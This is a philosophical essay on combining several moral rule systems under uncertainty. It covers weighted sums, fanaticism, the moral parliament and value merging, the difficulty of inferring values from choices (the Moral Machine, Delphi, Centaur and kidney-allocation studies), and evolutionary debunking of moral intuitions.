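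One remedy is to rescale the systems' scores to match, for example by giving each system's best available option 1 and its worst 0. Taking the food then wins again by 0.6 to 0.4, but the result depends on options that the woman would never choose. She could also turn her brother out of the house, which scores −80 under the kinship system and 10 under the property system, because it involves no theft. Under the kinship system, leaving the food is much better than turning him out, so its rescaled score rises from 0 to 0.9. The total for leaving the food becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, while the total for taking it is still 0.6, so she would now leave it. Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's scores, but this method can have the same defect.

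The problem is less serious when weights measure attachment. In the formula, a weight matters only through its product with the scores, so doubling the property system's scores has the same effect as raising its weight from 0.4 to 0.8. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.43 for kinship and 0.57 for property. We could say that the woman cares more about property than we thought, and no further fact about her would make the new weights wrong. A credence, however, has a meaning that doesn't depend on the scores. Someone who is 40% confident in a theory still needs to know how its scores compare with those of its rivals.

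### Absolute prohibitions

Some rules allow no trade-offs. If the property system forbids theft whatever the consequences, its score for taking the food is minus infinity. Multiplying this by any positive weight still gives minus infinity, so the woman must leave the food however small the property system's weight is. If her kinship system also has an absolute rule against letting a brother starve, both options score minus infinity and the formula can't rank them.

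Replacing infinity with a large number leaves a milder form of the same problem. Szabo and colleagues imagine a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is an even chance that they are at home. The robot assigns a credence of 0.99 to a form of utilitarianism that favours the left room, for instance because the vast majority of people with a stake in its work accept it. It assigns 0.01 to a theory with a very strong duty to help a person in plain sight.

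| Choice | Utilitarian score (0.99) | Duty-based score (0.01) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the right because of a theory with a credence of only 0.01. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues define it formally and prove that, under expected choiceworthiness, one can add a theory with as little credence as one likes to any set of theories and acts and have it decide the outcome. This is a strong objection if the weights are credences. If they are attachments, it is hard to see what the example would mean, because a person who lets one rule override everything else she cares about is more than slightly attached to it.

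Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives to the sum. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores for each act, up to a chosen share of the total weight. If that share is 10%, it excludes the duty-based theory and the robot goes to the left. The weighted median ranks each act by the score that has at most half of the weight above it and at most half below. They prove that it is never fanatical, but admit that it ignores every other theory as soon as one has more than half the weight. It is also insensitive to weights below that point. In the woman's original model, any two of the three systems have more than half the weight between them, so the weighted median is always the middle of the three scores, as it would be if the weights were equal.

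### The moral parliament

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a rule that requires no common scale. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its weight. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person does not have to act at random. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism lives mostly for herself but gives some of her income to a cause that utilitarians consider extremely important.

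The case of the neighbour's food shows how such a bargain could work if we give the woman a third option, to take one day's food and leave payment for it.

| Option | Kinship score (0.6) | Property score (0.4) | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Take all the food her brother needs | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Take one day's food and leave payment | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Take nothing | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

Taking everything has the highest weighted sum. In the parliament, kinship has 60 delegates and property has 40. If they all vote for their favourite option, the kinship delegates expect a score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and the property delegates expect 4.6. But suppose that 40 of the kinship delegates agree to vote for the compromise if all the property delegates do the same. The compromise then has 80 votes, and taking everything has 20. The kinship delegates now expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 and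 the property delegates expect 5.0, so both groups gain from the deal, and the compromise wins. Doubling the property scores would not change this result, because each group compares only its own expectations.

Newberry and Ord count this as a major advantage. Most people would like an option that is fairly good by both theories, whereas a weighted sum tends to select options that are excellent by one theory and terrible by the other. But the result depends on the delegates' false belief. If the kinship delegates knew that the majority always wins, they would vote together for taking everything and score 10 instead of 6. Newberry and Ord explicitly stipulate this ignorance, which is acceptable in a thought experiment but makes the parliament less plausible as a description of how a person's motives interact.

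The model also doesn't determine which bargain the delegates will strike. In this example, both groups gain from any deal that leaves between 10 and 28 votes for taking everything. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops the idea using bargaining theory. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two groups' gains, would leave 19 votes for taking everything.

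Because the parliament relies on voting, it can also produce cycles like the one over the sack of grain. Separate votes can even leave every system worse off. Suppose the woman considers three proposals in turn. Each gives two of her systems a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, and a different system loses each time. Every proposal passes, since any two systems have a majority, but each system gains 2 in total and loses 3. The delegates could prevent this by bargaining over all three proposals together. Taken to its limit, this would mean settling every choice of a lifetime in one session, which Newberry and Ord admit would be of little practical use.

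### Weights that depend on the situation

So far the weights have been fixed, but people seem to construct a new rightness function for each situation, as Guzmán and colleagues argued from their war study. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) adjust the weights separately for each act and rescale them to add up to one. They argue that a theory that requires someone to predict distant consequences should get less weight when she has no time to work them out, and that a theory that relies on rules should get less weight in situations the rule-makers didn't foresee.

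This adjustment can overturn a unanimous verdict. In Szabo and Modgil's example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin that many diabetics may need. Act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each act, has a starting weight of 0.6. Under it, saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates elsewhere, has a starting weight of 0.4. Under it, the insulin scores 4 and the patient 3. The insulin therefore scores higher under both theories. But the robot calculates badly, so wherever a score rests on calculation, Szabo and Modgil multiply the theory's weight by 0.1.

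Both scores for the insulin require calculation, so after rescaling the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, and the total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the patient, two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives, so it needs no calculation. The weights become 0.06 and 0.40, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling, and the total is 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot saves the patient, although the insulin scores higher under both theories.

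Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of aggregation rules, and they think it is acceptable. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. In their illustration, each department of a university admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. Anyone who understood the admissions figures would look at each department, rather than the total, to decide whether the departments favoured men. In the same way, one might look at the two theories separately and save the insulin.

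The reversal also depends on where each theory's zero lies. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level scores, they become 1 and 0, and that theory still ranks the insulin higher by the same margin. The totals are now 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin. In an ordinary weighted sum, such a shift would not change the choice. A person who adjusted her weights for each situation, but used the same weights for every act within it, would avoid this problem, though her weights could still be inconsistent from one situation to the next.

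### Merging the systems into one

Instead of combining verdicts, a person could try to merge the systems themselves, by averaging how strongly each of them supports each value. According to one argument from online discussions of how to combine many people's values, the average is usually worse than any one of the systems that went into it. The argument measures the internal conflict of a value system like this:

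conflict = −Σ c<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>

The number v<sub>i</sub> runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly someone holds value i. The number c<sub>ij</sub> runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far values i and j recommend the same behaviour. The sum covers every pair of values, and a lower result means less conflict.

Suppose that courage goes well with both soldiering and turning the other cheek, so c is 1 for each of those pairs, while soldiering and turning the other cheek recommend opposite things, so their c is −1. A soldier fully committed to courage and soldiering, and not at all to turning the other cheek, has a conflict of −1. So does a pacifist fully committed to courage and turning the other cheek, and not at all to soldiering. Averaging the two gives a person with full courage who is half committed to soldiering and half committed to turning the other cheek. Her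 conflict is −(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25) = −0.75, higher than either of theirs. She is also unstable, because she could lower her conflict to −1 by committing fully to soldiering.

How general this is depends on how values go together. The gap between the conflict of the average and the average conflict equals

Σ c<sub>ij</sub> cov(v<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>)

where the covariance is positive if people who hold value i strongly also tend to hold value j strongly. Averaging therefore raises conflict when people tend to hold compatible values together. The argument takes this for granted on the grounds that evolution and reflection have already made people's values more compatible than a random mixture would be. The way political opinions come in packages is some evidence for this, though parties and friends may assemble the packages for reasons that have little to do with compatibility.

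It is less clear that people should want to minimise conflict. A shopper who likes large loaves and low prices has values that usually recommend different loaves, but she has no reason to start liking small loaves. The measure also depends on how finely we divide the values. A single value has a conflict of 0, but if we describe it as two values that always recommend the same thing, the conflict drops to −1. So the argument gives no general reason to prefer a value system with a lower score. Its best point is that the midpoint between two coherent ways of life may not be coherent, which gives the woman a reason to keep her systems separate and combine only their verdicts.

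### Resolving one person's contradictions

In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) describes human values as contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. They are contradictory when a person's firm opinions conflict, as family loyalty can with concern for everyone. They are underdefined when a person has no firm opinion and her answer depends on how the question is worded. A reader objected that wanting to eat and wanting to be thin amount to an orderly trade-off. The objection is right about many of Armstrong's examples, which are conflicts rather than strict contradictions, but it is weaker against opinions that depend on wording.

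In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong asks how an AI system could turn one person's untidy values into a single consistent scale for ranking outcomes. He argues that people have looked for solutions that are too elegant. A theory like hedonistic utilitarianism covers every case but ignores a large part of what people value. Armstrong aims instead for an adequate result, which must not be disastrous by the person's present values. Anything she values strongly must also influence the result strongly, unless her other values weigh strongly against it.

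His procedure gives each of a person's values a weight and records which other values each one endorses or condemns. When two values condemn each other, adjusting both weights at once makes each adjustment depend on the other. Armstrong therefore puts the values in order, lets each one change only the weights of those after it, allows no weight to fall below zero, and averages the results over all possible orders. Suppose the woman believes that her family should come first, with a weight of 0.6, and that nobody should favour their own family, with a weight of 0.5, and that each belief fully condemns the other. If family loyalty is first in the order, it keeps its 0.6 and reduces impartiality to zero. If impartiality is first, it keeps its 0.5 and reduces family loyalty to 0.1. The averages are 0.35 for family loyalty and 0.25 for impartiality.

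If a person has not yet formed a value, the procedure uses the average weight she would give it in possible futures where she thinks about the question without anyone manipulating her. For example, someone who has never considered liposuction might oppose it if she first hears of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but accept it if she first hears of it as a way for efficient people to save effort. Armstrong says that defining which futures count is a critical problem he has not solved.

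The procedure always yields a consistent ranking, but only because of choices Armstrong made, such as averaging over orders, and he calls many of them arbitrary. He would let a person's opinions about the procedure modify it, but this can't satisfy everyone. Some people would rather be 100% total utilitarian than 99.99%, so no mixture satisfies them. Others would reject any account of their values simply because someone else had worked it out.

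The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that there is a correct way to settle such matters. A person who reflects on her values can end up in many different stable positions, depending on what she reads, in what order, and at what age. She may have views about which kinds of reflection to trust, but she could idealise those views in more than one way too, and the same problem recurs at every further step. The Center also suggests, on mostly anecdotal evidence, that moral views harden by about the age of 25, which would make early influences especially important. If it is right about the many stable positions, two women who start with the same rule systems and weights could each reflect carefully, arrive at a consistent morality, and still disagree about the neighbour's food.

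## Whether the rules and weights can be recovered from a person's judgements

According to premise 4, no short, consistent set of principles reproduces a person's moral verdicts. According to the fallback proposal, several weighted rule systems would. Collecting many of one person's judgements and looking for the shortest model that fits them is a flawed test of both claims. Some versions of the fallback fit every possible set of judgements, so a good fit is no evidence for them. A model that misses a few judgements may also still be right, if the person made those judgements by mistake.

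### Why enough rule systems fit anything

Economists usually explain a person's choices by a single ranking, from which she takes the highest option available. If she chooses this way, removing an option she would not have taken never changes her choice. People often violate this condition. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) proves that N − 1 rankings can account for any pattern of choices among N options, if different rankings can decide on different occasions.

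Consider again the woman with a sack of grain to give away, whose kinship, suffering and agreements systems rank her brother, her cousin and the neighbour differently. Suppose she applies the Borda count to whoever is available. She then chooses her brother over the cousin, the cousin over the neighbour, the neighbour over her brother, and the cousin when all three are there. No single ranking produces these choices, but these two do between them:

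- cousin, brother, neighbour
- neighbour, brother, cousin

The first ranking accounts for both choices of the cousin, and the second accounts for the other two choices.

The general proof works the same way. It starts with an option that she does not choose when every option is available, such as her brother. For each of the other options, it uses a ranking that puts that option first and her brother second, which makes N − 1 rankings. Whenever she chooses someone else, the ranking with that person first explains the choice. Whenever she chooses her brother, someone must be missing, because she does not choose him from the full set. The ranking that puts the missing person first explains this choice, because her brother is the highest of those who remain.

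With three options there are 24 possible patterns of choice. Only six of them fit a single ranking, but all 24 can be explained with two. So nobody could refute the claim that the woman has two rule systems by watching how she divides her favours among three people. With ten options, nine rankings are enough to fit any choices she makes from the 1,013 possible sets of two or more.

A perfect fit would not reveal which systems she has either. The rankings "cousin, neighbour, brother" and "brother, cousin, neighbour" explain her four choices just as well. These are the rankings of her suffering and kinship systems, so an observer who found this pair would miss the agreements system, and one who found the first pair would conclude that no part of her puts her brother first. Liang (2016) proves in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* that most sets of rankings are impossible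 to tell apart in this way, even if the person never makes a mistake.

In these models a single ranking decides each choice, as if one rule system had all the weight in that situation and none in the next. The problem remains even when the rule for combining rankings is fixed. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) studied people made up of several "selves", each with its own values, whose preferences a known rule combines into one decision. They found that such a model can typically fit any pattern of choices unless the researcher limits the number of selves. A 2012 version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, showed that under one further assumption a model generally needs at most five selves ("reasons") for each inconsistent choice ("mistake"). Four inconsistent choices would then need at most twenty selves, and perhaps far fewer.

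These results concern aggregation rules, such as the Borda count, whose outcome can depend on which options are available. By contrast, a sum with fixed weights and fixed scores never produces circular choices, so circular choices would refute it. But a person who used such a sum would make the same choices as someone with a single rule system, so her choices could not show that she had more than one. The weighted model amounts to a claim about her only if its defenders limit the number of systems or specify in advance how the situation may change the weights. The function that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the war dilemma meets this condition because it has only two terms.

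Counting rankings is a crude way to limit a model, though. Kalai and colleagues describe a person who does the most moral thing available unless the sacrifice is too great, in which case she does what is best for herself. Suppose the woman can give away either half her grain or a handful. She gives half. If she can also give all of it, that becomes the most moral option, but it would ruin her, so she gives a handful. The extra option makes her give less, yet two rankings, one moral and one selfish, describe her choices accurately.

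A person who always takes the middle option follows a one-line rule, but a theorem by Kalai and colleagues implies that, if there are 100 options, it takes at least 41 rankings to reproduce her choices. They suggest a better explanation would be that she tries to balance two opposed considerations every time. A description in which a few systems act together can therefore be much shorter than one in which many take turns.

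### Brevity against fit

Adding rankings always improves the fit, so a researcher needs a rule for when to stop. Liang's method adds a fixed penalty for each ranking to the number of choices that none of the rankings explains, and looks for the lowest total. In her invented example, diners choose among ten main dishes. They follow one ranking when the menu includes frogs' legs, which suggest a skilled chef, and another when it doesn't, and they sometimes make mistakes. The best single ranking explains 47% of their choices on average. Two rankings explain 93%, and a third adds only 3 percentage points. Explaining every choice would take six. Liang proves that her method finds the correct number of rankings with high probability, provided that the penalty is well chosen, there are enough observations, the real preferences differ clearly in the data, and the mistakes form no pattern of their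 own.

A small set of invented moral judgements shows the same trade-off. The woman considers eight cases in which somebody could take food without permission.

| Case | Life at stake | For a relative | Owner can spare it | Her judgement | One rule | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | May take | May take | May take |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | May take | May take | May take |
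| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | May take | May take | May take |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | May not | May take | May not |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | May take | May not | May take |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | May not | May not | May not |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | May not | May not | May not |
| 8 | No | No | No | May take | May not | May not |

The single rule, that one may take the food only to save a life, gets three of the eight cases wrong. The three rules permit taking food to save a relative's life, to save a stranger's life if the owner can spare the food, and to feed a hungry relative if the owner can spare it. They get only case 8 wrong. A list of all eight verdicts has no errors.

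If each rule counts as much as λ errors, the totals are λ + 3 for the single rule, 3λ + 1 for the three rules and 8λ for the list. The three rules have the lowest total if λ is between 0.2 and 1. Above that range the single rule is best, and below it the list is best. The table does not determine λ, but new judgements can show whether the additional rules were worth adding, because the rules, unlike the list, have implications for a ninth case.

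The number of rules also depends on the form that rules may take. In the first seven cases, the woman allows someone to take food when at least two of the three conditions hold. A weighted model with three equal weights and a threshold expresses this more briefly than three separate permissions. Ten conditions produce 1,024 cases, but the model still needs only ten weights and a threshold. This works only if each condition has the same weight in every case. If the importance of kinship depends on the owner's need, and both depend on who caused the shortage, the model needs a separate number for each combination and soon becomes almost as long as the list.

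### Telling values from mistakes

In case 8, the woman would let someone take food that its owner needs and give it to a stranger who is not in danger. She may have misread the question, in which case the weighted rule describes her morality perfectly. Or she may believe that food belongs to whoever is hungry, and then the rule leaves out something she values. Premise 4 concerns thousands of such judgements, and whether it is true depends on how many of them we dismiss as mistakes.

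Phil Goetz, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, raised this question in *Human errors, human values*. In 2009, two computer scientists had published a method that let a computer justify refusing to push one person onto the tracks to save five. They considered this a success in modelling moral decisions, but Goetz thought they had taught a machine to be irrational. He then discussed a choice between torturing one person for 50 years and giving an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Most people choose the specks. Some of them said that human values include rounding tiny harms down to nothing, but Yudkowsky called this an error of reasoning.

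Goetz also compared the desire to punish criminals with the desire for sex. Many people want criminals punished even if there is a cheaper and painless way to prevent crime. Most of his readers called this an error, because punishment probably evolved to reduce crime and people can now do that better by other means. By the same reasoning, the desire for sex would be an error, since it evolved for reproduction and people could reproduce with much less trouble. Hardly anybody accepts that conclusion. So knowing what a disposition evolved for does not tell us whether it is a value or a mistake.

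He concluded that trying to encode human values in machines was pointless until someone had a general procedure for telling the two apart. He suggested that people must first agree that only utilitarian ethics is valid. But this settles the trolley case in advance, by declaring that the reluctance to push is a mistake.

A commenter proposed a more neutral test based on symmetry. If two situations are alike in every way that matters and people judge them differently, at least one judgement is wrong. This works well for the disease problem, where the two wordings describe the same programs. It works less well for the switch and the footbridge, because a utilitarian thinks these cases are alike in every way that matters and a defender of double effect does not. The commenter accepted that people must decide which symmetries override which intuitions, and this decision already expresses a moral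 view.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even unlimited observation of a person's behaviour can't separate her values from her mistakes. They divide a person into a reward function, which records how much she values each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner would produce the same behaviour. The woman might care about her brother and about property, and usually act sensibly on both concerns. She might never make a mistake and want to do exactly what she does, including what look like slips. She might want nothing and act from habit. Or she might want the reverse of what she seems to want, and reliably choose whatever serves her aims worst.

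Some of these descriptions are absurd, but Mindermann and Armstrong show that simplicity does not favour the sensible one. The woman's behaviour follows from her true planner and values, so the shortest description of her behaviour is hardly longer than the shortest description of that pair. Adding a brief instruction to the description of her behaviour, such as "and this is exactly what she wants", gives one of the absurd pairs. The descriptions of the absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than that of the true pair. They may well be shorter, because the true pair also contains information about which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

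The theorem doesn't rule out finding the shortest description of the woman's verdicts, which is all that descriptive reduction requires. But that description won't show which parts of it are her values. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay about the theorem, points out that in physics, two theories with identical predictions are equally useful. With values, the ambiguity matters in practice, because a friend who wants to help the woman should do opposite things depending on whether she wants her brother fed or starved.

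Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which they cannot derive from observation alone. An observer might assume, for example, that the order of questions should never affect a moral verdict, that people mostly act in ways that serve their values, or that a judgement someone takes back on reflection was a mistake. If the woman looks at case 8 again and says that she misread it, the last assumption implies that her first judgement was a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other every day and agree about most of them, so the theorem is no reason to think that values are unknowable. But it does mean that a utilitarian and a Kantian could agree about every judgement the woman has ever made and still disagree about whether premise 4 is true of her values.

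### Models fitted to real judgements

Researchers have nevertheless tried to estimate people's moral weights, often to program machines. The largest dataset comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing somebody. By 2018 it had collected about 40 million decisions. According to *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), each visitor saw about 13 scenarios and chose between two outcomes in each. The scenarios varied the number of victims and whether the car had to swerve. They also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, men or women, or humans or animals, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

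Thirteen answers are too few to determine one person's weights on so many features. In 2018, Richard Kim and colleagues addressed this with a hierarchical model, which treats each person's weights as variations on those of a group. Suppose the group's average weight on saving children is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimate from one visitor's answers alone is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.2. The model gives the group average four times as much influence, because the group figure is more precise, and arrives at 0.66. This is a sensible way to predict her next answer, and Kim and colleagues concluded that they could usefully describe an individual's values from little data. But the estimate depends mostly on other people's answers, so it is weak evidence about how her own morality is organised.

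Two years later, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used the same data to study how much detail a model needs. They trained a neural network to predict the decisions, then looked for cases where a simple weighted model differed most from the network. Each case suggested a missing feature or an interaction between features. Adding these one at a time produced a readable model that predicted about as well as the network. In this narrow setting, a limited number of weights and interactions seem to capture nearly everything that is predictable about the decisions.

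Those weights may not be people's values, because visitors to the site had to choose one group or the other. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat the two groups equally, and most preferred this for features such as sex and social status. A model fitted to forced choices can therefore assign someone a weight on a feature that she thinks should not count.

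Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules*, studied the rule against jumping a queue. Each of 301 participants judged between 6 and 12 scenarios set at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. In one scenario, somebody goes straight to the cashier to ask for a new spoon. Participants also estimated how the interruption would affect various people in the queue, and what would happen if everyone in that position were free to do the same. Simple rules predicted the judgements poorly. For example, the cases participants approved of did not divide neatly by whether the person jumping the queue wanted the main service or something else.

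Awad and colleagues then built a preference network, a diagram in which the situation affects a person's estimates, which in turn affect her verdict. In the simpler version, each of six estimates counts as a vote for or against, and the majority decides. It predicted 78.7% of the verdicts correctly. XGBoost, a standard machine learning program, was equally accurate, although Awad and colleagues claim that their approach outperforms its competitors. The network is also not very short, since it stores a vote for each combination of 25 scenarios, six estimates and four levels of each estimate, or up to 600 votes, to account for about 2,500 judgements. Because it pools the participants, it doesn't reveal any individual's weights.

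Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, start from a philosophical model much closer to Ross's. In their example, a man has promised his mother to eat a piece of cake, which gives him a reason of weight 2 to eat it. His own pleasure adds another 2. Giving the cake to his hungry niece has 3 in its favour for her hunger and 2 for her pleasure, but 3 against because she stole a toy that morning. Eating the cake therefore wins by 4 to 2. Other facts can change a reason's weight without being reasons themselves. If his mother had forced the promise out of him, its weight might fall to zero, and the two options would tie.

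Alcaraz and colleagues tested whether a program could learn such weights from verdicts. They generated a random network of considerations, calculated the right answers to 500 cases and hid the weights. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best, then learned from 200 of the cases. With 50 considerations, it got about 90% of the other cases right. Giving every consideration the same weight got 62% to 73% right, depending on how the considerations combined. The paper reports that the learned weights added 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but its tables imply 22 to 28. The program was given which facts matter and whether they count for or against, and most of its success came from this information.

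The experiment also shows that a program can predict judgements successfully without assuming the right formula for how they were made. Alcaraz and colleagues used four formulas for how considerations modify each other's weights. Programs that assumed the wrong formula did about as well as those that assumed the right one, and sometimes slightly better. All the data was artificial, so it shows how the method performs when a weighted morality exists, but not whether anybody has one. An older program called GenEth derives explicit principles from experts' verdicts, but according to Alcaraz and colleagues someone first has to remove any inconsistencies from the data. Using those principles as evidence that people's judgements are consistent would therefore be circular.

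Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, uses no explicit considerations. It is a neural network trained on 1.7 million moral judgements about situations described in everyday English. It classed killing a bear as wrong, but as acceptable if done to save a child, though not if done to please a child. Human raters agreed with up to 92.1% of its verdicts. But members of the public soon found that it would approve of genocide if the question added that this made everybody happy. Apparently the positive wording affected the verdict more than the act itself did. By the time a journal account of the project appeared in 2025, general-purpose language models could make similar judgements without special training.

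More recent models predict people's choices better but do less to explain them. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the behaviour of new participants better than most specialised theories, including in kinds of experiment absent from its training, such as moral dilemmas. Critics replied that a model with billions of adjustable numbers can imitate people without working as they do. Centaur's success shows that people's choices have a pattern, but not that anyone could state that pattern in a few axioms.

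Research on who should receive a donated kidney has moved towards models that people can read. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues gave the same people the same choices between patients in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. No model with fixed weights could predict such answers perfectly, and some of its errors would come from people changing their minds. In 2025, Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about similar choices. The participants weighed the same features differently, used shortcuts to simplify hard cases, and sometimes changed their opinions as they talked.

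Cyrus Cousins and colleagues responded the same year with a model that first passes each feature through a learned rule, such as ignoring age differences below some threshold, and then combines the results in a fixed way. The model matched or exceeded the accuracy of earlier models of the same decisions. This is probably the best evidence so far that a restricted version of the fallback can describe individuals, though only for one type of decision and a handful of features that the researchers selected.

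### Whether the list of weights is finite

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that such models could cover all of morality. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. His main argument is that the same fact can count in favour of an act in one situation, against it in another, and not at all in a third. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to him, but it stops being a reason if the borrower discovers that he stole it from the library. On this view, borrowing, promising and causing pleasure have no fixed weights to discover.

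Generalists, who believe that moral principles exist, can answer that Dancy has described the reason too loosely. On their view, the reason to return a book is that one borrowed it from someone with a right to it, and this always counts in favour of returning it. Dancy replies that the new version will have exceptions too. The rightful owner may want the book to burn it, or may have forgotten it and be about to give it away. He thinks we have no guarantee that the list of qualifications ever ends.

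But the force of a reason can vary according to a principle. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give the example of pleasure, which might count in favour of an act except when it is pleasure in someone else's suffering. That principle is short, and it implies that the same fact counts differently in different situations. The model that Alcaraz and colleagues use has the same structure. Every reason has a default weight, which changes only when some further fact strengthens, weakens or cancels the reason. Dancy's examples are compatible with this, so they do not prove particularism, though they do show that a list of reasons with one fixed weight each is too simple.

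Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a more ambitious argument for generalism in 2000. People learn to use words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and largely agree. They argued that this would be inexplicable if right acts had nothing in common that a finite mind could pick up. Dancy can reply that a person may recognise a pattern by its resemblance to earlier cases without having any principle that states it. Delphi has this kind of competence. It applied its training to new cases, although nobody had given it a principle or could extract one afterwards. Yet everything it learned is contained in about 11 billion numbers. So the generalists are right that a finite description can produce moral verdicts, but this one is far too long to count as a few axioms.

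We could tell a manageable morality from the kind Dancy describes by how quickly the errors disappear as we add exceptions and interactions. The errors levelled off early for the Moral Machine, but its designers had decided in advance which features a scenario could have. No one has listed all the facts that could matter in the case of the woman and her neighbour. He might have refused her brother food in an earlier famine, or his full store might come from a field that once belonged to her family.

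## What the evolutionary origin implies about which principles are right

Suppose that no short set of principles reproduces the woman's judgements about the neighbour's store. A utilitarian can answer that her judgements are not the test of what is right, and the evolutionary argument gives this answer some support. According to premises 1 and 2, natural selection built the dispositions behind people's judgements for their effect on gene copying, which gives anyone who accepts those premises a reason to ask whether the judgements deserve any weight. If they don't, failing to fit them is no objection to an elegant theory. Evolutionary history would then make a normative reduction easier to defend, even though it makes a descriptive one unlikely.

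### Why origins do not settle what is right

Shortly after he published *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin wrote to a friend that a Manchester newspaper had made fun of him for proving that might is right. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, points out that Darwin knew he had proved nothing of the kind. The Social Darwinists did argue this way when they said the state should not protect the poor because this would interfere with natural selection. Even if protecting the poor did interfere, they still needed a moral argument that interfering is wrong.

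Singer, an Australian utilitarian philosopher, applies the same reasoning to ordinary morality. He thinks that selection explains why people recognise duties to their relatives and to those who have helped them, but denies that it justifies these duties. The woman may care about her brother because ancestors who cared about their siblings left more copies of their genes. This doesn't show whether she ought to feed him. True beliefs have causes too, and a child may believe that seven eights are fifty-six only because a teacher drilled her.

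The cause of a belief can still affect how far a person should trust it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose a man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave him a pill designed to produce this belief. He has lost his reason for believing it, because the pill would have had the same effect whatever grew in Australia. This doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does grow wild there.

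Philosophers call a discovery like this an undercutting defeater. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, contrasts it with a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite. If a man is on trial, the news that someone doctored the evidence undercuts the case against him, whereas a reliable alibi rebuts it. An evolutionary debunking argument tries to undercut a moral belief by explaining how it evolved. If such an argument succeeds against the woman's belief that she has a special duty to her brother, she loses a reason to think she has the duty but gains no reason to think she doesn't. A utilitarian therefore needs separate support for the utilitarian principle.

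### The argument for discounting intuitions

Philosophers usually attack utilitarianism with examples. In one by H. J. McCloskey, a sheriff can stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. Utilitarianism seems to imply that he should, most people judge that he should not, and the critic concludes that the theory is false. Singer replies that this objection is only as good as the judgement it relies on. His case for distrusting such judgements, and for trusting the utilitarian's principle instead, comes down to four claims:

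- Natural selection explains the intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism.
- It favoured these intuitions for their effect on reproduction, whether or not they were true.
- An intuition with that kind of origin is no evidence against a moral theory.
- Natural selection does not explain the judgement that everyone's good matters equally.

To support the claim about origins, Singer quotes David Hume, who observed around 1740 that people's affection is strongest for their children and weakens through nephews and cousins to strangers, and that their sense of duty follows the same order. This is also the order of genetic relatedness. Singer explains the trolley judgements in a similar way. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close quarters, so they evolved an immediate emotional response against hitting and pushing, but none against throwing switches. He says it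 makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and another became possible only recently.

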